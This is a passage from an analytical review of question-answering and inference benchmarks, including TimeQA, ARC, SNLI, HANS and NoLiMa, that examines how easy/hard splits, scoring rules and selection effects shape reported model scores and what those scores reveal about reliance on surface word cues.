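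TempReason, a related benchmark, supports this reading. According to Xiong and colleagues, it has an open-book form, where the model reads an article, and a form based on a list of facts. On the same level of TempReason, *AdapTime*'s basic prompt averaged 4,345 tokens and NeSTR's input averaged 707. DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.6 with *AdapTime*'s basic prompt, while the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.1 with NeSTR. Dai and colleagues do not state what text TISER received, so its TimeQA scores are harder to interpret.

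Other experiments changed the text and kept the model fixed. *Question Answering as Programming for Solving Time-Sensitive Questions* tested GPT-3.5 with a chain of thought. The model scored 22.0 and 18.5 using text that the researchers' system had gathered for the question, and 48.0 and 33.7 when given only the paragraph with the answer and the three paragraphs before and after it. In 2021, BigBird's scores on the paraphrased questions had dropped to 13.9 and 10.4 when it first had to find the right passage in all of Wikipedia.

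When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini first pick out the sentences with relevant dates, GPT-4o's score rose from 39.95 to 45.15 on the easy questions and from 29.95 to 34.12 on the hard ones. When they instead gave GPT-4o short lists of dated facts that a model had extracted from the page, it scored no more than 30.10 on the easy questions and 26.30 on the hard ones.

*AdapTime* may also have helped its models by giving them answer options. The only question it works through in full, about where the Russian scientist Mikhail Lomonosov was studying in January 1736, comes with six options, one of them "Unknown", and the printed chain of thought eliminates them one by one. The paper does not state which benchmark this question belongs to. Neither its description of the experiments nor its prompt templates mention options, so it is uncertain whether the models saw any on TimeQA. If they did,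 they could copy the accepted wording instead of finding their own, which would raise exact-match scores in particular.

The marking method partly explains Zhou and colleagues' low scores. Partial credit adds 16 to 19 points to their exact-match scores for GPT-4o and o4-mini, compared with 0.5 to 8 points in the other studies in the table. Many of the two models' answers must therefore have shared words with the accepted answer without matching it exactly. Zhou and colleagues do not describe cleaning up the answers before comparing them, and their prompts for these two models contain no example of how an answer should look.

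One of their training results is evidence of a formatting problem. After ordinary training on TimeQA's answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.6 on the easy questions by word overlap but only 3.70 by exact match. The researchers suggest that such training teaches a model to produce answers that are similar to the correct ones but not identical. But FiD, which was also trained on TimeQA's answers, matched them exactly about 60% of the time.

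The choice of score can change which model has the larger easy-hard gap, and so which one ranks higher on surface matching if the gap is taken as a measure of it. By exact match, GPT-4o's gap is 10.0 points and o4-mini's is 7.0. By word overlap, they are 6.6 and 10.3. Xiong and colleagues kept differences in wording from affecting the scores of their open models by also having each model choose from a list of candidate answers. This raised Llama 2 70B's scores from 58.3 on easy questions and 49.3 on hard ones to 63.1 and 55.1, and the gap shrank by only one point.

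Marking alone cannot explain the low score. Even with partial credit, Qwen2.5-7B got only 18.1 on the easy questions in Zhou and colleagues' test. Of those 2,866 questions, 322 have no answer, so a program that declined every question would have scored 11.24 by exact match, more than Qwen2.5-7B's 8.90. (Chen and colleagues' easy test has 2,997 questions, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference.) The low score therefore reflects difficulty in reading the page, answers in an unexpected form, or both, and is not a measure of the model's ability to compare dates.

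The systems in Dai and colleagues' comparison have short contexts but still show large gaps between easy and hard questions, from 7.9 points for TISER with Qwen3-14B to 22.5 for TISER with Qwen2.5-7B. Dai and colleagues also ran NeSTR themselves with Qwen2.5-7B and broke down the hard questions by form. It scored 68.53 on intervals, 62.37 on single dates, 65.17 on "after" and 76.88 on "before", its highest score despite the ambiguity of those questions. Easy questions are nearly all intervals, so the interval score is the closest to a like-for-like comparison with the system's published easy score of 85.10. It is more than 16 points lower, which suggests that the mix of question forms accounts for little of this system's gap.

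### The effect of a chain of thought

If a model misses hard questions because it picks a name near a matching date, having it write out the dates and compare them should help more on hard questions than on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues tested this with the first five models below, and *AdapTime* tested it with the last two. The scores are exact match. Xiong and colleagues seem to have swapped two of the hard scores, which are switched back here.

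| Model | Direct answer, easy / hard | Gap | Chain of thought, easy / hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 35.2 / 34.1 | 1.1 | 36.7 / 30.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.9 / 42.7 | 1.2 | 51.8 / 43.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3 / 49.3 | 9.0 | 55.2 / 44.7 | 10.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0 / 50.6 | 13.4 | 56.5 / 43.6 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 / 54.6 | 17.0 | 66.2 / 61.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.5 / 56.9 | 10.6 | 69.4 / 62.9 | 6.5 |
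| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.8 / 68.8 | 12.0 | 85.3 / 75.6 | 9.7 |

The prediction holds for the three newest models. With a chain of thought, GPT-4, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3 each gained 6 to 7 points on the hard questions and fewer or none on the easy ones. Most of the older models did no better on the hard questions, and some did clearly worse.

Xiong and colleagues attribute these losses to unreliable intermediate steps. They checked 100 chains of thought by hand on their own test, and 31% of those produced by prompting alone contained errors of basic knowledge, such as placing 1978 after 1983. A model that makes such mistakes gains nothing by writing out a comparison of dates, and on an easy question the extra steps may lead it away from an answer that a simple search would have found.

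Having the model write intermediate text seems to matter more than what the text contains. *AdapTime* tested three additions to DeepSeek-V3's basic prompt, one at a time. Splitting the question into smaller ones raised the hard score from 68.8 to 77.0, writing a timeline raised it to 76.0, and checking the answer against the document raised it to 75.9. These scores are all close to the 75.6 of an ordinary chain of thought. The full method, in which the model decides which of these steps to take, reached 77.7.

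The gap can also narrow because a model does worse on the easy questions. With self-refinement, in which the model criticises and revises its first answer, DeepSeek-V3's gap fell to 1.2 points, smaller than the workers' gap in 2021. Its hard score was 76.4, about the same as with a chain of thought, but its easy score fell to 77.6, below its score with the basic prompt. GPT-4's gap narrowed by 12.6 points, of which 5.4 came from a lower score on the easy questions.

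On the Lomonosov question, a model reasoned carefully but was marked wrong. According to the article, Lomonosov received a scholarship to the St. Petersburg Academy in 1736, after studying in Moscow. Using an ordinary chain of thought, the model, which *AdapTime* does not name, set out this sequence correctly, noted that the text does not establish where he was in January, and chose "Unknown". The accepted answer is the university at the St. Petersburg Academy. *AdapTime* presents this as a failure of the ordinary method, but the model's reasoning had some merit, because answering the question requires more precision than the article provides.

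GPT-3.5 gained much more when a program did the comparison. In *Question Answering as Programming for Solving Time-Sensitive Questions*, the model wrote the facts and their dates as code, and a short program then checked them and chose the one whose period best fitted the question. Given the same few paragraphs around the answer, the model's easy score rose from 48.0 to 52.6 and its hard score from 33.7 to 46.7, which narrowed the gap from 14.3 points to 5.9. Since the text was the same, the model must have missed the additional hard questions earlier because it failed to collect the dates properly or to compare them, not because it lacked the right paragraph.

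STAIR also relies on code, but its gaps are still between 10 and 17 points. It falls back on a language model for about a fifth of the hard questions. Dai and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to text that does not convert cleanly into dated facts, question dates that touch several plausible answers, and question types the code does not cover.

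## Splits built from the questions that simple programs fail

Chen and colleagues sorted TimeQA's questions by a rule about dates, without running a model. Other researchers choose a program that can only match surface features, run it on every question, and label the questions it gets wrong as hard. They don't need to know in advance which surface cues a dataset contains. But the program can fail because the question lacks a cue, the cue points to a wrong answer, the program made an unlucky guess, or the answer key is wrong.

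### ARC and its two solvers

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions, most with four options, from school tests for children aged about 8 to 13. The Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong, and the Easy Set contains the other 5,197.

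The first program, a retrieval solver, looks for a sentence that states the answer. It joins the question to each option and sends the result to a search engine that covers about 50 billion tokens of web text. It keeps only sentences that share at least one content word with the question and one with the option, then picks the option whose best sentence has the highest search score.

The second program measures how strongly the words of the question and of each option are associated in the same web text. For two words or short phrases x and y, it computes the pointwise mutual information,

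PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur within ten words of each other. The product p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The solver averages this number over all pairs of question phrases and option phrases, and picks the option with the highest average.

Both solvers correctly answer "pressure" when asked which property of air a barometer measures. The web text has sentences such as "Air pressure is measured with a barometer", and "barometer" and "pressure" often occur together. Both fail when asked which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but the web text has no sentence stating this, and "mineral" is strongly associated with the wrong option "hardness".

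Clark and colleagues then ran these and other programs on the test questions:

| Program | Easy Set | Challenge Set |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval solver, original web text | 74.5 | 1.0 |
| Co-occurrence solver | 77.8 | 2.0 |
| Retrieval solver, 14 million science sentences | 62.6 | 20.3 |
| BiDAF, a neural reading model | 50.1 | 26.5 |
| DGEM, a neural model that checks whether a sentence supports an answer | 59.0 | 27.1 |
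| TableILP, which reasons over tables of science facts | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The first two Challenge scores are near zero by design, and the few points come from ties. When the retrieval solver searched a different collection of text, its Challenge score rose from 1.0 to 20.3, so its near-total failure was specific to the original collection. The solver still did slightly worse than guessing, probably because some of the same wrong options score well in both collections.

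None of the other programs did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set. Clark and colleagues partly attribute this to their similarity to the retrieval solver, since nearly all of them begin by fetching sentences that resemble the question. TableILP does not, and its Easy and Challenge scores differ by only 9 points, compared with 24 or more for the others. But its tables cover few topics, which also keeps its Easy score low.

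The collection of science sentences mentioned relevant knowledge for about 95% of a sample of Challenge Set questions. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) had ten people label Challenge questions for *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*. They likewise found that the collection often contained useful sentences, even though simple retrieval returned irrelevant ones. The Challenge and Easy sets have similar distributions of school grades, with eighth-grade questions making up 41.4% of the Challenge Set and 41.2% of the Easy Set.

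Language models have since done far better, partly because the test format changed. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) compares two formats. In one, the model sees only the question, and the researcher measures the probability the model gives each option as a continuation. In the other, the model sees the question and all the options together. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on the Challenge Set in the first format and 93% in the second. The change helped much less on the Easy Set, so the gap between the sets shrank, by as much as a factor of six for one model.

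Some questions are hard to answer when each option is considered alone. For example, nobody can tell whether "puppy" is the right answer to "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" without seeing the other animals. Borchmann had a language model classify the questions, and it put 31% of the Challenge Set and 21% of the Easy Set in this category. ARC's two original solvers scored each option separately, which probably helped to put such questions in the Challenge Set. Researchers who later tested language models in the same way put the models at the same disadvantage.

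Developers seldom reported which format they used. The published Challenge scores of Meta's largest models rose from 57.4 for Llama 2 to 92.9 for Llama 3. When Borchmann showed both models all the options, they scored 79.6 and 91.3, so only about a third of the published rise reflected a better model. Several open models had passed 90% by 2024, so the set leaves little room to tell strong models apart. Researchers still use it, for example in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

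### A classifier that sees half of each item

The Stanford Natural Language Inference collection (SNLI) tests whether a program can tell if one sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true, possibly true, or definitely false given another sentence, the premise. For example, if the premise is that two dogs are running through a field, it is definitely true that there are animals outdoors, possibly true that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and definitely false that the pets are sitting on a couch.

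To build SNLI, paid online workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers' writing habits often revealed the label. The researchers trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labeled 67% of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

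For false hypotheses, workers often used words like "nobody" and "no", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For true hypotheses, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" or "outdoors". For hypotheses that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentences longer. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were of this kind.

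Gururangan and colleagues labeled the items that the classifier got right as easy and the rest as hard. Three of the best models of the time, which saw both sentences, scored 92% to 93% on the easy items and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on the workers' habits. But the models must also have compared the sentences, because a model using only the classifier's cues would have gotten almost all the hard items wrong.

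Which items count as hard depends on the classifier. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained two classifiers on hypotheses from a filtered version of SNLI. One that used only individual words was 64% accurate, and one based on BERT was 72% accurate. If the items a classifier gets wrong count as hard, the first would label 36% of the items hard and the second 28%.

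*HypoNLI* (2020) used a stricter definition, under which an item is hard only if all the telltale patterns in its hypothesis point to a wrong label. A model that relies on these patterns should therefore do worse than guessing on the hard items. The size of this hard split also depends on the threshold chosen for how reliably a pattern must predict a label before it counts.

Gururangan and colleagues warn that hard items may still contain surface cues. For example, if researchers remove the false hypotheses that contain "no", the word remains mostly under the other two labels and becomes a new cue. Removing easy items also removes legitimate inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. They suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead.

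### How selection creates a gap by itself

A split based on a program's failures can show a large gap even if the questions contain no surface cues. Suppose a program guesses at random on 1,000 questions with four options each. It gets about 250 right, which become the easy split, and the other 750 become the hard split. The two groups differ only in the program's luck. Three programs with no ability at all would then score as follows:

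| Program tested | Easy split | Hard split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program that sorted the questions, with the same answers | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| A relative that repeats half of those answers and guesses the rest | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50 points |
| An unrelated program that guesses | 25% | 25% | 0 points |

On the easy split, the relative repeats a correct answer on half the questions and guesses correctly on a quarter of the others, so it scores 62.5%. On the hard split, every answer it repeats is wrong. If it repeats a share s of the answers, the gap between its two scores is s, however hard the questions are. Real models can resemble one another in this way because they share training data, design or an initial retrieval step.

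Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in real models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four datasets with AFLite, which works in rounds. In each round, it trains many weak classifiers on random portions of one model's internal representations of the items, then removes the items that most of the classifiers get right. The researchers repeated the filtering with 18 different models and tested fully trained versions of all 18 on each filtered set.

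The filtered sets were harder for almost every model, so the procedure found questions that models in general struggle with. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied texts, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45% (guessing gives about 33%). But a model's score usually fell further when the researchers had filtered with the same base model. In those cases, all but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter.

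A similar effect appears when people write questions until a model fails. In the second and third rounds of the ANLI collection, writers tried to make the model RoBERTa-large fail. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large scored markedly below chance on these rounds. They advise against measuring the difficulty of a hard set with a model that helped to build it.

### Two heuristics on twelve datasets

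Sugawara and colleagues gave a reading model only the first two words of each question. They also found the sentence in the passage that shared the most words with the full question. They classed a question as hard if the model got no credit from the two words and the answer lay outside that sentence, and as easy otherwise.

They applied this to 12 datasets, using BiDAF for seven and another neural model, the Gated-Attention Reader, for the five multiple-choice ones. The scores below are exact match for the first five datasets, word overlap for MS MARCO and NarrativeQA, and the percentage of correct choices for the rest.

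| Dataset | Full question | First two words | Hard split | Share of questions in hard split | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 67.9 | 14.0 | 38.7 | 15.7% | – |
| AddSent (SQuAD with distracting sentences) | 42.6 | 9.4 | 18.2 | 25.4% | – |
| NewsQA (news) | 40.2 | 19.4 | 27.9 | 30.0% | – |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 44.0 | 14.4 | 30.0 | 59.8% | – |
| QAngaroo (linked facts) | 43.8 | 42.6 | 2.3 | 36.9% | – |
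| MS MARCO (web searches) | 36.4 | 25.1 | 15.4 | 12.5% | – |
| NarrativeQA (stories and film scripts) | 43.7 | 13.0 | 39.6 | 28.2% | – |
| MCTest (short stories) | 34.3 | 33.9 | 4.3 | 62.4% | 25 |
| RACE (English exams) | 42.7 | 37.7 | 23.5 | 58.8% | 25 |
| MCScript (everyday situations) | 75.5 | 71.1 | 28.7 | 27.1% | 50 |
| ARC Easy | 43.9 | 37.0 | 20.6 | 53.9% | 25 |
| ARC Challenge | 30.1 | 29.0 | 15.6 | 66.4% | 25 |

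On SQuAD, the overall score of 67.9 and the hard score of 38.7 imply an easy score of about 73, a gap of about 35 points. The rule about wording can be checked separately because it does not depend on the model's answers. BiDAF scored 71.4 when the answer was in the most similar sentence and 56.6 when it was not, which is fairly good evidence that matching words helped the model. The further fall to 38.7 is harder to interpret because it could mean either that the model could no longer use the cue in words like "when", or simply that the researchers had selected questions on which it does badly.

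The other datasets suggest that selection matters a great deal. Hard scores are lowest relative to full scores on the datasets where the model did almost as well with two words of the question as with all of it. QAngaroo's questions are database entries, such as "country of citizenship" followed by a person's name, and the model needed little more than the first part. It scored 42.6 from two words and 43.8 from the full question. Removing the questions it could answer from two words removed nearly all the questions it could answer, and its score fell to 2.3. On NarrativeQA, where two words helped much less, the score fell by only 4 points.

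The two-word result on QAngaroo is strong evidence that the model ignored most of the question. The hard score of 2.3 adds little further evidence, because it mainly reflects how often the model gave the same answer to the short and full versions of the question.

MCTest shows the problem most clearly. The model scored 34.3% with the full question and 34.9% with only the first word, so the full question did not help, and neither score was far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The hard split contains 62.4% of the questions, almost as many as the 66.1% that the model got wrong when given only two words. If the model mostly repeats those answers when given the full question, it will get almost all the hard questions wrong. It scored 4.3% on them, far below guessing, so this score cannot measure reasoning alone.

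The model scored below the guessing rate on the hard splits of all five multiple-choice datasets. The rule about wording cannot explain this for MCTest, RACE and MCScript, because the model did slightly worse on these datasets when the answer was in the most similar sentence. Removing those questions should not have lowered its score.

The reported sizes of the two ARC splits do not quite fit the definition. For example, 53.9% of ARC Easy questions are listed as hard, but only 51.3% have answers outside the most similar sentence. The researchers may have applied the second condition differently to multiple-choice questions.

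Sugawara and colleagues did not intend their hard questions to become a new benchmark. Citing Gururangan and colleagues, they warn that filtering could introduce new biases. They recommend that designers instead keep both heuristics in mind while collecting questions.

### Faulty questions among the hard ones

A program also fails when a question has no supported answer or the answer key is wrong, so such questions can build up in a hard split. Sugawara and colleagues checked 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset by hand, 720 in total. The person checking did not know which split a question came from or how the model had answered.

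Their results partly support the claim that the hard questions demand more reasoning. Among the valid questions, word matching was enough to answer a larger share of the easy ones than of the hard ones in 10 of the 12 datasets. In SQuAD, it was enough for 59.1% of the easy questions and 21.7% of the hard ones, while 22.7% of the easy questions and 47.8% of the hard ones required general knowledge. Questions that required combining several sentences were also more common in the hard split in 10 of the 12 datasets, but not in SQuAD.

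In some datasets, the passage also supported the answer more often for easy questions than for hard ones. The passage did not support the answer for one question (3.3%) in the easy sample from ARC Easy and nine (30%) in the hard sample. The textbook passages left out the necessary information, so the exam questions themselves may have been fine. Even so, a perfect reader who guessed on the unsupported questions would score about 97.5% on the easy sample and 77.5% on the hard one, a 20-point gap without any pattern matching.

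Other datasets did not follow this pattern. In ARC Challenge, unsupported questions were more common in the easy sample (46.7%) than in the hard one (33.3%), and in TriviaQA they were equally common in both. All the sampled MCTest questions were valid, so faulty questions do not explain the model's 4.3% score on that dataset. Each sample had only 30 questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

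Phang and colleagues found related evidence in SNLI and MultiNLI, where five people had labeled each test item. Those people disagreed more often on the items that survived filtering, and the disagreement was greater when the filtering model was stronger. Such items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Averaging a simple model's scores over many questions makes the easy and hard labels depend less on luck, but it doesn't correct faults in the dataset. Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, studied emrQA, a collection of questions about patients' medical records that a program had generated from templates. They labeled whole templates as easy or hard by a simple model's average score on each, so that a single unlucky answer would not decide a label. But when they examined 100 errors by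 a stronger model, they traced 90 to the dataset. In most of these, the model had found the key information but marked a slightly different stretch of text from the dataset's answer.

The answer key was especially poor for the questions about medication. When medical experts wrote their own answers to 50 of these questions, only 26% of their answers matched the key exactly. A template could therefore be "hard" just because its answers in the key were poorly extracted from the record.

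Averaging over many models does not solve the problem either. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, estimated the difficulty of questions from the answers of up to 5,000 language models. They assumed that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The researchers then showed a language model groups of easy and hard questions, asked it to propose explanations for the difference, and tested the explanations on other questions.

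On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an error in the reference answer had a larger effect on difficulty than any other factor. Only about 1% of the problems had such an error, but they were 3.7 units harder on average, enough to lower a 50% chance of success to about 2%. Problems in which each result feeds into the next calculation were 1.5 units harder, which lowers a 50% chance to about 18%. A hard group limited to the very hardest problems would therefore include many with faulty reference answers.

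Most of the other factors concerned the work needed to answer a question, such as deriving a rate or putting at least five things in order. When Cui and colleagues edited questions to add or remove such work, accuracy usually changed in the expected direction. Questions that models fail can therefore be hard because of the work needed to answer them, although the failure alone does not show this.

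### Whether people find the same questions hard

If models fail certain questions only because a surface cue is missing, people should find those questions no harder than the others. *Difficulty Controllable Generation of Reading Comprehension Questions* (2018) provides a partial test. Gao, Bing and colleagues labeled a SQuAD question easy if two reading models both answered it exactly and hard if both failed, and they dropped the questions on which the models differed. They trained the models from scratch for each portion of the data, so that neither model was trained on the questions it was used to label. This gave 44,723 easy and 31,332 hard questions.

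Three people then rated the difficulty of 100 questions from each group on a scale from 1 to 3, with 3 the most difficult. The easy questions averaged 1.90 and the hard ones 2.52. The labels therefore reflect a difference that people also notice, not just quirks of the two models. But this weakens the case that the models' failures come from pattern matching, because people might also score lower on the hard questions. The ratings are not enough to estimate how much lower, because the raters judged how difficult the questions were, and Gao and colleagues did not report how well people answered them.

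The two groups also differed in a surface feature, the distance between the answer and content words from the question that appeared in the same sentence. This distance averaged 7.67 words for easy questions and 9.71 for hard ones. A program that looks for answers near matching words would therefore do better on the easy group, but the ratings suggest that the groups also differ in other ways.

More recent models agree less with people about which questions are hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used medical, English and SAT exam questions whose difficulty was known from tests on real students. More than 20 language models estimated the difficulty, and the average rank correlation with the students' results was only 0.28. Difficulty calculated from the models' own errors matched the students' results even less closely. Many questions that were hard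 for students were trivial for the models.

These results are compatible with the 2018 ratings, which compared two group averages, used much weaker models and relied on people's impressions. Cui and colleagues cite an intermediate result for WinoGrande, a test of what pronoun-like blanks refer to. When people judged which of two questions was harder, they agreed with the difficulty estimated from models' answers 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A split based on models' failures needs its own human scores, because people's performance on it cannot be predicted from the label "hard" or from the models' results.

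## Tests that remove or reverse the shared words

TimeQA's splits and the splits built from programs' failures both compare different groups of questions, so any other difference between the groups can add to the gap. A paired design compares two versions of the same item that differ only in the cue. If the item has an obscure subject or a confusing passage, both versions share it, so it doesn't add to the gap. The second version is hard to write because an edit that removes a cue often also changes the work the reader has to do.

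### One item in two versions

A researcher could leave the question "Who was director of the Tolby Observatory from 1994 to 2003?" as it is and rewrite the passage: "Ivo Lantz served as director for eleven years from 1983, Maren Holt for the next nine, and Petra Quill for the eight after that." The facts and the answer are the same, but the passage no longer contains "1994". The model also has to add 11 to 1983, so if it fails, it may have relied on the matching date or got the sum wrong.

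When an edit does leave the work alone, pairs are more informative than two separate groups. Suppose a model answers 1,000 items in both versions:

| | Right without the cue | Wrong without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the cue | 600 | 150 |
| Wrong with the cue | 50 | 200 |

The model scores 75% with the cue and 65% without it. It got 150 of the 1,000 items right only with the cue and 50 right only without it, which accounts for the 10-point difference, since (150 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.10. The margin of error on that difference is about 2.7 points either way, compared with 4.0 points if the same two scores came from separate groups of 1,000 questions. The researcher can also read the 150 items that the model lost and check whether the cue plausibly explains them. Answers also change for reasons unrelated to the cue, as the 50 items that changed in the other direction show.

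### Absent cues and misleading cues

An edit can remove a cue or make it point to a wrong answer, and the two kinds of edit measure different things. In the earlier calculation, r was the fraction of questions on which a reader performs the intended operation, and c and g were the chances that the wording alone gives the right answer with and without a helpful cue. Let m be the chance when the cue misleads. Then

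accuracy with a misleading cue = r + (1 − r)m.

The model in the earlier example, with r = 0.4, scored 85% with a helpful cue and 55% without one. If a misleading cue always works, m is zero and the score equals r, because it includes no lucky guesses. The model would then score 40%. This assumes that the misleading cue doesn't affect r. A reader who can compare dates may do so less often when there is an attractive wrong answer, and then the score understates what the reader can do on ordinary text.

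The best-known test with misleading words is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). Like SNLI, it tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. In every item, the first sentence contains all the words of the second. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor", though all its words occur there. A program that answers "follows" whenever the words are shared will be right on the half of the items where the second sentence does follow and wrong on the other half.

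BERT and three other models, all trained on MultiNLI, behaved much like that program. They were nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first, and usually scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when it did not. A score below guessing is strong evidence of a misleading cue, because a model that merely found the sentences difficult would not be expected to be wrong so consistently. The models improved greatly after training on similar sentences, so their original training data had done little to discourage relying on the shared words.

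### NoLiMa and the missing words

Many tests of how well language models use long texts hide one sentence in thousands of words of irrelevant material and ask about it. The question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence, which makes that sentence easier to find. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the repeated words. One of its hidden sentences is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, which also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony. Other items use everyday knowledge, such as that a vegan cannot eat fish.

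Lexical overlap between the questions and the text holding the answers averaged 0.069 in NoLiMa and 0.905 in the standard hidden-sentence test. It was 0.571 in the version of that test in RULER, a widely used collection of long-text tasks.

Low overlap would mean little if the surrounding text contained other clues or other possible answers. Modarressi and colleagues built the surrounding text from short snippets of ten books, so that a model could not rely on remembering a book. They used a program to find words resembling the questions' key words and removed the sentences with the closest matches. Llama 3.3 70B then read the text in chunks of about 250 tokens and flagged anything that might answer a question, and one of the researchers checked what it flagged. On a trial run with the real hidden sentences, the model scored 99.8%, so it should have flagged most unintended answers too.

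The test uses 58 pairs, each with a question and a hidden sentence. The researchers placed each hidden sentence at 26 positions in each of five texts, which makes 7,540 trials at each text length. This large number is slightly misleading because the trials reuse the same 58 pairs, which come from only five groups of sentence templates.

The control uses the same pairs in texts of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens. If a model knows that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden and can use that fact in a short text, ignorance of geography cannot explain why it fails in a long one. For each pair, the researchers took the highest of the model's average scores at the three short lengths, then averaged these across pairs to get the model's base score.

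| Model | Base score | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 94.2 | 72.1 | 42.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 94.4 | 90.1 | 68.2 | 48.4 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 86.4 | 63.9 | 48.2 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.1 | 81.6 | 49.0 | 24.5 | – |
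| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5 | 85.4 | 61.7 | 29.8 | – |

At 32,000 tokens, all but two of the 13 models in the main test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had fallen below half their base score. The results for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick come from an appendix on newer models. GPT-4.1 held up better than GPT-4o in long texts, but it stayed above 85% of its base score only up to 16,000 tokens, far short of the million-token limit its developer advertises.

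The base score is the best of three, so good luck inflates it somewhat. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, the base score was 84.7 and the score at 1,000 tokens was only 68.6. But the main result does not depend on the base score, because GPT-4o fell from 98.1 at 1,000 tokens to 69.7 at 32,000, and both of those scores were calculated in the same way.

The extra step in the harder questions mattered more as the text grew. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.2 on questions that needed one association and 25.9 on those that needed two. Models also did worse when the character's name came after the landmark, as in "The Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives." Modarressi and colleagues suggest this is because the models process text from left to right, so when they reach the landmark they can link it to a name that came earlier but not to one that hasn't appeared yet. People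 would probably find both orders equally easy, but the researchers report no human scores.

### Putting the shared words back

NoLiMa shows that models do badly on long texts when the shared words are absent. To attribute the drop to the missing words, the researchers also had to show that models do well on the same long texts when the words are present. They tested this with Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. In the first, the question named the landmark itself, repeating the key words of the hidden sentence. In the second, the question stayed the same but came with four names to choose from, one from the hidden sentence and three from the surrounding text.

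| Llama 3.3 70B | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question names the landmark | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| One association | 84.1 | 73.2 | 56.2 |
| One association, four names given | 98.7 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| Two associations | 57.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Two associations, four names given | 96.3 | 94.6 | 87.2 |

When the question names the landmark, length makes no difference. But this version also removes the association, because the reader no longer has to know where the opera house is. The version with four names keeps the association, so it is closer to a true pair. The model can look up each name in the text and check which one fits Dresden.

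Giving the model four names also lets it guess, but guessing alone cannot explain the improvement. Picking a name at random whenever it would otherwise have failed would have raised its scores at 32,000 tokens to only about 67 and 44, and it scored 93.1 and 87.2. A list of names does narrow the search in a way that an ordinary shared word does not, so the result overstates how much a single repeated word helps. Still, the model's main difficulty was finding the right sentence, since it clearly could make the association in a long text once something led it there.

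The researchers then made the shared words misleading. They added a sentence such as "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper", well away from the hidden sentence. The added sentence repeats the key word of the question but names no character, so it offers no wrong answer to copy. Even so, GPT-4o's base score fell from 99.3 to 93.8 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 97.3 to 84.4. The longest text in which GPT-4o kept 85% of its base score shrank from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

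Modarressi and colleagues explain both results by attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word contributes to what a model writes next. In simplified form, the weight on the hidden sentence is

w = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(s_j)),

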